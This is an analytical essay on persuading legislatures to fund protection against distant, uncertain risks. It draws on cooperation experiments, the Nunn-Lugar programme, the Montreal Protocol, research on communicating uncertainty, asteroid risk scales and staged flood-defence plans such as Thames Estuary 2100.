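The theory behind the game predicts that cooperation will collapse at a particular level of uncertainty. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.05, for a net cost of €0.95. If the range is *w* chips wide and the group's total falls inside it, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/*w*, which is worth 15/*w* euros to the buyer. The chip is therefore worth buying only if 15/*w* is more than 0.95, which means *w* must be less than about 15.8. A range of 145 to 155 is narrow enough, but 140 to 160 is too wide.

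| Threshold | Value of one more chip in avoiding the loss | Groups that avoided it | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 for the chip that reaches 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain, the rest with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None, though one group cut the risk by 7% | 18% |

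Even with the widest range, every group would have been better off buying enough chips to be safe. They failed because each student had a reason to leave the expensive chips to somebody else. In the pair's earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), players still cooperated when they did not know how large the catastrophe would be, as long as they knew the threshold that would trigger it.

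This helps explain why advocates are tempted to replace a wide range with a single number. People may cooperate as though the threshold were known, but only while they believe the number, and real thresholds are seldom known to within a few per cent. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that looking for physical signs of an approaching threshold is a more honest way to narrow the range. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that such signs may come too late or be false. They recommend penalties for countries that don't cooperate, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

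The experiments fit negotiations between countries better than a vote in one parliament, because a parliament can tax everybody and does not have to rely on each citizen to buy the expensive chips. The students also knew when effort was needed, but not how much. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) tested an uncertain date. As the title indicates, the uncertainty encouraged players to respond to each other's contributions but also polarised the groups. An uncertain date may therefore harm cooperation less than an uncertain threshold, though the evidence is weak because it comes from one experiment.

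### What a missed date costs

Most evidence about false alarms comes from weather forecasting, which produces enough warnings for researchers to compare. In the United States, tornadoes have killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false warnings, which suggests that residents there learn to ignore warnings. A legislature might hear only one or two warnings about a particular catastrophe in a generation, so it has much less chance to learn whose warnings to trust.

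In *Apocalypse now*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did. Rode and Fischbeck advise scientists to make smaller predictions over shorter periods, so that people can see how accurate a forecaster is before they have to decide what to do about a catastrophe.

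A simple calculation shows how much less a legislator should trust a warner if the predicted disaster hasn't happened by the date given. Suppose the legislator starts out thinking the warner is equally likely to be right or wrong about the danger. If the warner is right, the chance of the disaster happening by that date is whatever the warner said. If the warner is wrong, there is still a 5% chance that it happens by then for some other reason.

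Suppose there is a 50% chance that the warner is right, and the warner gives a 95% chance that the event will happen by a certain date. The date would pass without the event 5% of the time if the warner is right and 95% of the time if the warner is wrong. If it does pass without the event, the chance that the warner is right falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95), or 5%. If the warner had given a 50% chance instead, it would fall only to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%.

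| Chance the warner gave | Chance the warner is right if nothing happens | Chance the warner is right if disaster strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 20% | 46% | 80% |

A warner who says 95% instead of 50% therefore gains little if the disaster comes and loses most of their credibility if it doesn't. Moving the deadline costs more each time. Two quiet dates in a row, each with a stated chance of 50%, leave about a 22% chance that the warner is right. (None of this is a reason to say 50% when the evidence really does support 95%.)

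The calculation changes if people act on the warning. Suppose they repair the computers, and the repairs cut the chance of disaster to 5% even if the warner was right. The date is then equally likely to pass without disaster whether the warner was right or wrong, so the chance that the warner was right stays at 50%. An uneventful New Year's Day in the United States was therefore poor evidence that the year 2000 problem had been imaginary. An uneventful day in countries that had done much less to prepare was better evidence that people had exaggerated the problem.

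Few voters will make this calculation, so an advocate has to explain before the date what it would mean if nothing went wrong that day. Bennett did that in the last months of 1999, and many people still decided that he had been wrong all along. It is safer to set dates for the work than for the danger. The Delta Committee asked for new safety standards by around 2013 and gave no date for a flood. If 2013 had passed without the standards, members of parliament could have asked the minister why, and the committee's warning would have been no less credible.

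## Does appealing to the national interest work?

Even if the date for the work is sensible, legislators may ask why their taxpayers should pay for it, especially if much of the benefit will go to foreigners or people not yet born. Advocates often respond with a *national-interest frame*, presenting the measure as serving the country's security, prosperity or identity. The Delta Committee appealed to Dutch identity. In two American cases from the last years of the Cold War, advocates appealed to security and to money.

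No single committee is responsible for a harm that may affect everybody in 2080. If an advocate can describe it as a threat to national security, the defence committee has a reason to hold hearings, and the money can come from the defence budget, which is usually much larger than the foreign aid budget. Describing it as a cost to taxpayers can give the finance committee a reason to take part. Members can also vote for a measure without sharing its sponsors' concerns. Someone who doubts climate forecasts might still support wind farms because they reduce gas imports.

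Appealing to the national interest is honest only if the country would gain more than it pays. If a country pays the whole cost *C* of a measure and receives a share *s* of the worldwide benefit *B*, this is true when *sB* is greater than *C*. Suppose a measure costs 10 billion and prevents 100 billion of harm worldwide. A country that would have suffered 20% of the harm gains 20 billion, so it should pay even if nobody else does. A country that would have suffered 5% gains only 5 billion. It has a selfish reason to join a treaty that shares the cost, but not to pay alone, even though the worldwide benefit is ten times the cost.

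### Paying to dismantle an enemy's weapons

In August 1991 a coup failed in Moscow and the Soviet Union began to break up. Its roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons were in what would soon be four countries. In early November Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Les Aspin, his House counterpart, added a $1 billion plan to a $291 billion defence bill while the two chambers were reconciling their versions. The money would have helped the Soviets dismantle their arms complex and paid for humanitarian aid.

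The plan lasted about a week before Nunn withdrew it on 13 November. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, and other Republican senators had told the defence secretary they would not vote for the bill if it kept the plan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill*, Democrats were uneasy because their leaders had been accusing President George H. W. Bush of neglecting problems at home, and Harris Wofford had just won an upset election to the Senate by stressing those problems. The White House said only that it had "no objection".

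Twelve days later the Senate passed a smaller version by 86 votes to 8. Nunn's main partner this time was Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. Dole cosponsored it and Wofford voted for it.

| | First plan | Senate version, 25 November | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing and destroying weapons | Shared a total of up to $1 billion | Up to $500 million | Up to $400 million |
| Food and medicine | Included in the same total | Separate amendment, up to $200 million | Separate title, up to $100 million |
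| Outcome | Sponsors withdrew it | Passed 86–8, and the airlift 87–7 | Took effect in December 1991 |

In the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), several senators denied that the money was foreign aid. Robert Byrd, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, said he had mostly voted against foreign aid for years and did not want his West Virginia constituents to mistake this money for it. He supported the amendment because it would make the United States safer and might eventually free defence money for American infrastructure. Nunn agreed that it was not aid. Paul Sarbanes of Maryland warned that leaving the weapons intact could cost the defence budget far more. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, compared the $500 million with the trillions already spent to counter Soviet missiles.

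These senators had different aims. Byrd hoped for a smaller defence budget, while Mack defended the plan as a proper use of the existing one. They could vote together because the national-interest frame did not require them to agree on how the country should use the savings.

### What changed in twelve days

Appealing to the national interest cannot alone explain the reversal, because Nunn had done so the first time too. He promised "dramatic dividends" in fewer Soviet weapons and argued that reducing the Soviet threat was the best way to find money for schools and health care. His colleagues told him that they agreed but that their voters wanted help for Americans first.

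The sponsors changed the plan more than they changed the argument for it. Mack told the Senate that they had removed humanitarian aid and retraining for Soviet soldiers and arms workers from the weapons amendment. The remaining provisions were easier to defend as serving American security. The airlift of food and medicine also passed, but as a separate amendment, so members could support one and oppose the other.

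The sponsors also dealt with members' fear of blame. Dole complained that Democrats had been attacking the president for helping foreigners, and asked them not to attack him for spending money that the Senate had voted to give him. Al Gore, then a Democratic senator, agreed that the president should not face partisan criticism for the spending. Byrd wanted the money to go through the normal appropriations process, and Nunn changed the wording to satisfy him.

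New information may have helped too. A group of senators had met Soviet scientists who were asking for technical and financial help, and Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican, said the scientists had made a compelling case. David Boren, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, described warnings from American intelligence agencies about instability in the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* reported that the White House supported the new version, but this support was probably not decisive, since Nunn told the Senate before the vote that he had heard neither opposition nor positive support from the administration.

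Nunn-Lugar, as the programme became known, is therefore only partly a case of a distant, uncertain risk. Nobody knew how likely a weapon was to go missing, but the programme's sponsors said disorder could come that winter. An advocate seeking money for a danger 40 years away could copy the way they redesigned the plan, but would not have the same news to support the request.

### The conditions

*The CFE Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) states that helping to secure and destroy Soviet weapons is in the national security interests of the United States. Congress put the Defense Department in charge of the work, took the money from the department's existing funds and counted it against the defence spending limit. The Nunn-Lugar programme therefore competed with other military spending rather than with domestic programmes, though Congress barred the president from taking money the armed forces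 needed for readiness.

Before any country could receive help with its weapons, the president had to certify that it was committed to:

- investing substantially in the work itself
- avoiding excessive military modernisation and not replacing the weapons of mass destruction it destroyed
- keeping material from old warheads out of new ones
- helping the United States verify the destruction
- complying with arms control agreements
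- respecting human rights, including those of minorities.

The president also had to tell Congress about each use of the money at least 15 days in advance and report on the programme every quarter. Recipients would repay the cost in oil, minerals or other goods where he thought it appropriate.

These conditions gave hesitant members an answer for voters who asked why they were helping an old enemy. The conditions were less strict than they appear, because the president had to certify only that a country was "committed" to them, and the law did not require him to spend anything. The weapons part of the act, the *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991*, received final approval on 12 December, less than a month after Nunn withdrew his first plan.

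### What Congress bought

The government was much slower to use the money than Congress had been to pass the bill. The following July, *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that most of the $400 million had not been assigned to specific projects. Congress still doubled the ceiling that year, to $800 million over two years.

Woolf (2002), in *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*, reports that the Bush administration spent less than $30 million in the first year, which some observers blamed on its lack of enthusiasm. American officials also had to negotiate a legal agreement with each recipient, and the one with Kazakhstan took until December 1993. By the end of 1994, authority to spend $329 million had expired. So the programme reached the fourth step on the scale of outcomes, a law, within weeks, but took years to fully reach the fifth,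 money that an agency spends.

Between the 1993 and 2002 budget years, Congress gave the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme roughly $300 million to $475 million a year, under presidents and congressional majorities of both parties. The sense of impending chaos had passed by 1993, so supporters found longer-term reasons to continue. William Perry, defence secretary under President Clinton, called the programme "defense by other means". At $400 million a year, it cost about 5% of the $8 billion or so that the Defense Department estimated in the mid-1990s it took to maintain and operate America's long-range nuclear forces each year. Supporters later stressed the danger that terrorists might obtain nuclear material. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015), spending on this and related programmes had reached about $1.65 billion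 across several departments by the 2013 budget year.

Appealing to the national interest also limited what the programme could do. In its first years, Congress allowed it to pay for housing for discharged officers and for cleaning up former military sites. The Clinton administration said such projects helped persuade Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to give up the weapons on their territory. Congress banned spending on housing from the 1996 budget onwards, and soon also on environmental restoration, job retraining and the conversion of arms factories. A House committee also opposed paying for a Russian plant to destroy chemical weapons, because it thought these weapons were more of an environmental problem than a threat to the United States. For two years, Congress refused to fund the plant's construction.

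Woolf also describes a dispute over whether the programme had made Americans safer. Supporters noted that Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had returned all their nuclear weapons to Russia, and that 600 kilograms of enriched uranium had gone from insecure buildings in Kazakhstan to Tennessee. But the audit agency found in 1995 that the aid delivered so far had generally had a limited material effect on destroying weapons, and Russia had begun dismantling missiles before much American help arrived. The administration replied that the promise of money had influenced the three governments before the money arrived. That is hard to prove but plausible, since all three had begun to question their earlier agreement to give up the weapons and had complained about the cost.

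### The sums on ozone

The Montreal Protocol is a better example of a distant harm. In 1987 governments agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The main harm to people would be skin cancer over many decades, and scientists had not yet settled what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica.

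President Reagan generally disliked regulation, and his administration was divided over controlling CFCs. His interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly preferred to encourage people to wear hats and sunglasses. His economic advisers compared the cost of the controls with the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer, and found that the benefits were far larger. Reagan backed a strong treaty, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0 in March 1988.

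In 1988, the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2075 and cost it about $21 billion. If the United States had cut its own use of CFCs and no other country had, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. The country would have gained by acting alone even if those benefits had been 60 times smaller than estimated. Supporters therefore did not need to appeal to the welfare of other countries, and legislators did not have to settle the exact size of the risk.

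The calculation was only one reason for the treaty. American chemical companies expected regulation at home and preferred rules that also bound their foreign competitors. The figures for other distant risks are rarely so favourable. For example, much of the benefit from one country's cuts in carbon emissions goes to other countries.

### Does a security frame persuade people about climate change?

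Some campaigners have presented climate change as a matter of national security, partly in the hope of reaching conservatives. In December 2010, Myers and colleagues (2012) tested this approach on a representative sample of 1,127 Americans. They randomly assigned each person one of three articles of about 610 words. Each article presented climate change, and the benefits of acting on it, as a matter of either the environment, public health or national security. Participants clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful or angry.

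The health article produced the most hope and the least anger, and the security article did the opposite, especially among people who already doubted or dismissed climate change, many of them conservatives. The two sentences that most angered these groups were both about security. One reported that a Pentagon review had called global warming a "key issue", and the other called limiting it a "win-win" for the climate and for national security.

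The researchers suggest that these readers may have felt that someone was using a value they cared about to persuade them of a claim they rejected. The readers may also have found the link unconvincing. Either explanation would be a problem for advocates who choose the frame to win over sceptics.

This evidence is limited, however. Only 352 of the 1,127 participants were in the sceptical groups, so only about 110 sceptics would have read the security article. Clicking on a sentence because it is annoying also doesn't necessarily mean opposing a policy. The people most alarmed about climate change also reacted most angrily to the security article, yet they found it slightly more hopeful than the others, so they may have been angry about the danger rather than the message.

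In *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, McCright, Charters and colleagues ran a later test on American adults recruited through a website that pays people for small tasks. They presented action on climate change as a matter of national security, economic opportunity, Christian stewardship or public health, and also tested the effect of a message denying climate change. The four frames had little or no effect on people's beliefs. The denial message lowered belief in climate change and support for cutting emissions soon, especially among conservatives. Advocates in a legislature can expect opponents to reply, so including the denial message made the test more realistic than showing people one side alone.

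Appealing to security can sometimes raise support for a particular policy. In an experiment by Lockwood (2011), which McCright and colleagues summarise, people were more likely to support expanding renewable energy when the reason given was energy security rather than climate change. The same appeal did not raise support for energy-efficiency rules or for helping developing countries deal with climate change. People can easily see how wind and solar power at home might make their country less dependent on foreign fuel, but not how aid abroad would. That does not explain the result for efficiency, which also reduces the need for imports. Presenting renewable energy as an economic opportunity lowered support for it, perhaps because people suspected that the new jobs would go overseas.

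All these experiments tested the public. State legislators who received emails about AI responded about equally to ethical and economic messages, so an advocate may not need the national interest just to get a legislator's attention. In 1991 the connection with security was also much easier to see, since many of the warheads could reach the United States, and the argument came from the chairman of the Armed Services Committee. Climate campaigners asked people to accept a longer chain of causes, often from sources they distrusted.

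### What happens when an issue becomes a security threat

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) examined this kind of argument in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In their theory of *securitization*, a speaker claims that something people value, such as a state or a way of life, faces a threat to its existence. The speaker then argues that ordinary politics is too slow and asks for exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency powers or spending outside the usual rules. The issue becomes a security issue only if the audience accepts the argument. The theory is about how people come to treat something as a threat, whether or not the threat is real.

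Buzan and his co-authors generally see it as a failure of normal politics when an issue is treated as a threat to national survival, and they would rather return such issues to open debate. If members accept that the nation's survival is at stake, they may stop asking whether a measure works or what it costs. When a risk calls for decades of spending, a legislature needs to keep asking those questions. Vink saw a similar logic in the Delta Committee's press release.

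Parts of the 1991 debate fit the theory. Boren told senators that the situation was grave but that he could not describe the classified evidence. Dole and Gore wanted to shield the president from partisan criticism. Congress designated the airlift money as an emergency requirement, which exempted it from the normal spending limits.

The weapons money, however, stayed within those limits. Byrd insisted on a normal appropriation, and members later argued about individual projects and cut those they disliked. The sponsors had used the language of security to get a hearing and then accepted ordinary oversight. That oversight was inconvenient for the officials running the programme, but it let members who distrusted the programme restrict it without ending it.

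### Rivalry or cooperation?

Another worry is that people who think about national security tend to think about enemies. In 1990 the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued against linking the environment with national security, partly because security thinking sets one nation against another, while environmental problems usually require nations to work together. Treating a risk as a security matter could also put the armed forces in charge of dealing with it, and their skills may not suit the job.

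The history of Nunn-Lugar gives some support to both concerns. Woolf reports that some analysts thought the Defense Department had the most influence over the programme because it controlled the money, and that it preferred to destroy missiles and other weapons. Other supporters thought loose nuclear material was the greater danger and wanted more spent on guarding it. In 1996 Representative Gerald Solomon complained that the United States was paying Russia to dismantle old missiles while Russia built new ones. His complaint is a reason to oppose the programme if security means being stronger than a rival, because the aid saves the rival money.

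Nunn replied that Russia received equipment and expertise for specific tasks, not cash. That answers the charge that Russia could spend the aid itself on new weapons, but not Solomon's point that the aid freed up other money. Supporters answered that point better by arguing that without American help Russia would probably have modernised its forces anyway and left more of its old weapons in place.

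The programme remains a strong counterexample to the claim that a security frame must lead to hostility. Congress used defence money to pay for cooperation with a country the United States had spent 40 years preparing to fight, and American and Russian officials worked together on some of their most closely guarded secrets. Ozone is another, since a calculation of American interests led to a treaty.

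But circumstances in 1991 were unusually favourable. Daniel Patrick Moynihan told the Senate that the Soviet people had come to see their own nuclear weapons as a threat to themselves, and Soviet leaders were asking for help. Both governments feared that the weapons would escape control, so making one side safer also made the other safer. In a race for a new technology, such as the one with China over AI, each side may fear that the other will succeed. The same appeal to security could then be a reason to go faster.

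## How can uncertainty be admitted without inviting delay?

An appeal to the national interest depends on an estimate of the harm, and opponents can always reply, often correctly, that nobody knows whether the estimate is right. Hiding the doubt is dishonest and may be found out, but admitting it gives opponents a reason to wait. The strength of that reason depends on what is in doubt.

| What is in doubt | The argument for waiting | What can answer it |
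|---|---|---|
| Whether the harm will come | "We may be paying for nothing." | The chance of the harm multiplied by the loss, as with insurance |
| When it will come | "We have plenty of time." | How long the protection takes to build |
| How bad it will be | "We don't know how big to build it." | A first stage that would be useful at any size |
| Which experts are right | "Come back when they agree." | A step worth taking even on the lowest serious estimate |

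A single scientist can have the first three doubts at once, but experts can disagree even though each of them may be quite confident. Disagreement is also the easiest doubt to exploit, because legislators can't judge the science themselves and an opponent needs only one dissenting expert. In 2002 the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republican politicians to keep the lack of scientific certainty at the centre of the debate on climate change. Tobacco companies had used the same tactic when scientists linked smoking to cancer.

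A legislature should wait for better information if it will arrive before the latest safe date to start and if building the wrong thing would waste a lot of money. But members who want to wait should be able to say what they expect to learn and when.

### Numbers and trust

Officials often fear that admitting doubt will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this on 5,780 people. In the first, people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or were told in words that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

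Across the four online experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. It also gave readers less information than the range did, so the experiments mostly compare precise and vague ways of stating uncertainty.

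Smaller differences in wording mattered too. Calling a figure "estimated" did not reduce trust, but readers did not notice that the figure was uncertain. Trust in the number fell when the researchers gave only a range, but did not detectably fall when they also gave a best estimate, even though the range was very wide. The best estimate was that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, and the range was 17,000 to 215,000.

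The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw a range noticed the uncertainty, but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. A later article, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, likewise found that a vague admission of doubt lowered trust in the information more than a range did. It advises officials not to replace a range they already have with a general caveat. But all these figures described the past or present, and a forecast for 2080 may be harder to accept.

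### Doubt and disagreement

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, reviewed 68 experiments on 38,947 people and looked at a wider set of outcomes, including beliefs and intentions. They sorted the messages by four types of uncertainty: a gap in knowledge, a range or probability, the possibility that science might change, and disagreement among experts or conflicting evidence.

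Most of the harmful effects came from messages about disagreement, which never had a positive effect overall. Gustafson and Rice reported only positive or null effects for ranges and probabilities, although their table includes an experiment by Johnson and Slovic in which a range raised trust but lowered perceived expertise. They also counted significant results rather than averaging effect sizes, and many of the experiments were small.

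*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found little difference, on average, between the effects of disagreement and technical uncertainty, which includes ranges. Disagreement made people's attitudes less favourable by 0.12 standard deviations, and technical uncertainty did so by 0.15. Neither affected credibility, while admitting gaps in knowledge raised it by 0.09. The reviews may conflict partly because they sorted messages differently, since Guo and colleagues' technical category also includes vague statements that a figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

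Another meta-analysis, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source across 28 studies, 23 of which had null results. An advocate who admits doubt therefore probably loses little trust. The evidence that disagreement is especially damaging is weaker than it looked in 2020.

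Claiming more agreement than exists is a poor solution. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen, who told people that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed about an environmental policy. Greater reported agreement raised support for the policy only among people who already trusted scientists, and lowered it among those who didn't, perhaps because they suspected collusion.

Experts who disagree can still report their doubts together. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, sources lose credibility when half the experts assert a danger and half deny it, compared with when all of them agree that the matter is uncertain. So a committee might hear from two scientists who expect different rises in sea level but have signed one statement giving the full range and saying that the dykes need repair under either forecast. (This is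 honest only if they both believe it.)

Admitting doubt may also affect supporters and sceptics differently. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected people to lose more trust when the uncertain evidence fitted what they already believed. If that is right, an advocate who gives a range risks losing a little trust among allies, who will probably vote for the measure anyway. But van der Bles and colleagues found that attitudes to immigration did not affect how people reacted to uncertain migration figures.

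None of this establishes how doubt affects a decision to act. In a study covered by Gustafson and Rice's review, Morton and colleagues found that uncertainty about climate change made people more willing to act when the message stressed what action could gain. This is encouraging, but their two experiments involved 208 students in total, so an advocate shouldn't rely on the result.

### What does "likely" mean?

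Many official reports express probabilities in words. The IPCC uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "very unlikely" for at most 10%. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested how people understand these terms by showing sentences from IPCC reports to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, in 17 languages.

People's interpretations of the IPCC's terms varied widely. On average, they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. Their interpretations came closer to the official meaning when each sentence also gave the range in numbers. Without numbers, "very unlikely" can therefore make a remote danger sound more alarming than the evidence supports, and "very likely" can make a well-established finding sound doubtful.

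Officials also interpret words for probability differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the report, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

### The asteroid that might have hit Earth

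Astronomers have to explain small and rapidly changing probabilities more often than most scientists do. They use the Torino scale, which rates a possible asteroid impact from 0 to 10 based on its probability and the energy it would release. Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised the scale, and astronomers adopted it at a meeting in Turin in 1999. Level 0 means the chance of a damaging collision is effectively zero, and levels 8 to 10 are for certain collisions.

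The original wording sounded more worrying than its designers wanted. It described level 1 as "meriting careful monitoring" and levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". In 2003 British newspapers ran alarming stories about a level 1 asteroid that had about a 1 in 909,000 chance of hitting Earth. In December 2004 another asteroid, Apophis, briefly reached level 4, with a 2.7% chance of an impact in 2029, before further observations ruled it out.

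In 2005, astronomers reworded the Torino scale, which rates asteroid and comet impact risks, but kept the way they calculated its levels. Level 1 became "normal", and levels 2 to 4 became "meriting attention by astronomers". The new wording also states that further observations will probably lower the rating to 0. At level 3, it says that the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than a decade away. The scale therefore shows who needs to act now and makes clear that most people do not.

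The new wording had its most prominent test in early 2025. A telescope in Chile had discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Astronomers thought it was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. In late January the estimated chance of impact passed 1%, which put the asteroid at level 3. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, while the European Space Agency (ESA) put the chance at 2.8%. NASA's estimate fell to 1.5% the next day, 0.28% the day after and 0.004% by 24 February.

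Astronomers expect the estimated chance of a hit to rise and then collapse when an asteroid is going to miss Earth narrowly. Suppose they know only that it will cross Earth's path somewhere along a line 1.3 million km long, and that every point on the line is equally likely. Earth is about 13,000 km wide, so the chance of a hit is 13,000 ÷ 1,300,000, or 1%. New observations shorten the line to 430,000 km. If Earth is still on it, the chance is now 13,000 ÷ 430,000, or about 3%. Once more observations shorten the line enough to exclude Earth, the chance drops to zero.

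The early estimates were not mistakes. In this simple model, for two out of three asteroids with a 1% chance of impact, the estimate drops to zero before reaching 3%. For the third, it reaches 3%, which keeps the average at 1%. About 97 in 100 of the asteroids that reach 3% will still miss.

ESA explained in its first announcement, in January, when the estimate was still rising, that an asteroid's chance of impact often rises at first and then quickly falls to zero. Without that explanation, each increase would have looked like a growing danger, and the final drop might have looked like an admission of error. ESA also expressed the risk as an almost 99% chance that this asteroid would pass safely.

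Newspapers still called 2024 YR4 a "city killer", and there is no way to know whether the old wording would have made the coverage worse. But an advocate can use the same method by telling a committee beforehand how an estimate may change and what each change would mean.

Asteroid astronomers have an unusual advantage, because the physics of orbits is well understood and a few weeks of observations can settle whether an asteroid will hit Earth. New research on ice sheets or pandemics may instead widen the range of estimates. An advocate who promises that the uncertainty will soon be resolved gives the legislature another reason to wait.

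### A first step and a rule for the next

The asteroid agencies had also agreed in advance what they would do at each level of risk, so nobody had to decide in January 2025 whether the danger was serious enough to mention. An international warning network notifies governments when an asteroid more than 10 metres across has over a 1% chance of hitting Earth. A second group starts planning possible space missions when an asteroid larger than 50 metres has over a 1% chance of hitting within 50 years.

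A legislature can handle slower risks similarly, with a staged plan. It pays for a first step now and adopts a rule for when to take the next one. The rule specifies a *trigger*, a measurement or event that requires a new decision.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a city will need a new flood barrier in 30 years, and scientists will know for certain in 10. The barrier costs 10 billion and takes 25 years to build. If the legislature waits for the answer, the barrier could be five years late. If it builds now, half the time it will waste 10 billion. But suppose it can spend 0.5 billion now on designs and land, which would cut the later building time to 18 years. It could then wait for the answer and still finish in year 28. The expected cost would be 0.5 + (0.5 × 10), or 5.5 billion, instead of 10 billion. (These are invented figures, and they ignore interest.)

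The best-known real example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which covers tidal flooding in London and the surrounding estuary until the end of the century. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began work on it in 2002, and the government adopted it in 2012. *Resilience unpacked* (Restemeyer, van den Brink and Woltjer, 2018) draws on the plan's documents and interviews with people who worked on it.

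The agency chose to build several smaller works over a long period instead of one huge barrier at the mouth of the estuary. It selected ten indicators to monitor, including sea level, building on the flood plain and public attitudes to flood risk. Each piece of work has a date by which it must be in place and a date for the decision, usually 10 to 20 years earlier.

The two leading options were to improve the existing Thames Barrier by 2070 or to build a new one by then. Both otherwise involved the same works at the same times, such as raising the river walls. The government could therefore start on those works without deciding which barrier London would need or knowing how far the sea would rise.

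### Do stages give legislators an excuse?

Critics of staging can say that it makes delay official policy. A legislature that wants to avoid spending money can approve a cheap first step, announce that it has a plan, and keep finding that conditions don't yet require the second step.

The man who initiated the Thames plan shared this worry. He told Restemeyer and colleagues that people would "take an optimistic view on the monitoring" and put off the decision. In 2015, three years after the government adopted the plan, the agency was still working out what level of each indicator was acceptable. A consultant complained that nobody was monitoring erosion, which affects the flood defences. Some local councils were unwilling to keep riverside land free of buildings because they thought the barrier already protected them.

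The Dutch borrowed the idea for their Delta Programme and had similar trouble. In theory, planners identify *tipping points*, the moments when a measure stops being effective (Restemeyer, van den Brink and Woltjer, 2016, *Between adaptability and the urge to control*). The team responsible for the Rotterdam region could not find any and concluded that the existing system was good enough. *Governance of Adaptive Delta Management in the Netherlands* (de Jong, 2021), a master's thesis based on interviews and policy documents, found that planners' maps showed only the preferred strategy, with no warning signs to monitor and no points at which to switch to another. The plans therefore gave less guidance on when to change course than they should have in theory.

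These are serious failings, but most of them come from leaving out the triggers or making them vague. Staging causes delay if the legislature would otherwise have built everything at once, but it gets the work started sooner if the legislature would otherwise have rejected the whole programme as premature. A staged plan can also speed up. When the Environment Agency updated the Thames plan in 2023, it moved the deadline for raising the river walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

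A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the work. Suppose a river wall is safe until the sea has risen 50 cm, and deciding on a replacement and building it takes 25 years. If the sea rises 8 mm a year, it will rise 20 cm in that time, so the trigger has to be a rise of 30 cm. At 12 mm a year, it will rise 30 cm, so the trigger has to be 20 cm. An agency that doesn't know which rate to expect should choose 20 cm and accept that it may build too early.

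The law can make evasion harder by specifying who takes the measurement and when they must publish it. It can also set a default in case nobody acts, such as requiring the minister to begin design work within a year of the trigger unless the legislature votes to stop it. Opponents would then need a majority to delay the work, instead of only needing to keep it off the agenda. De Jong found that Dutch officials reviewed their strategies on a fixed schedule, although under the theory they should do so whenever new information arrives. She expected the schedule to help in practice, and it at least gives critics a regular occasion to ask why nothing has changed.

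Triggers are much less useful when a harm may come suddenly or when there is nothing reliable to measure. This may be true of an AI catastrophe, whose probability experts also dispute. A legislature facing such a risk may have to set a fixed date for each step or take more of the precautions at the start.

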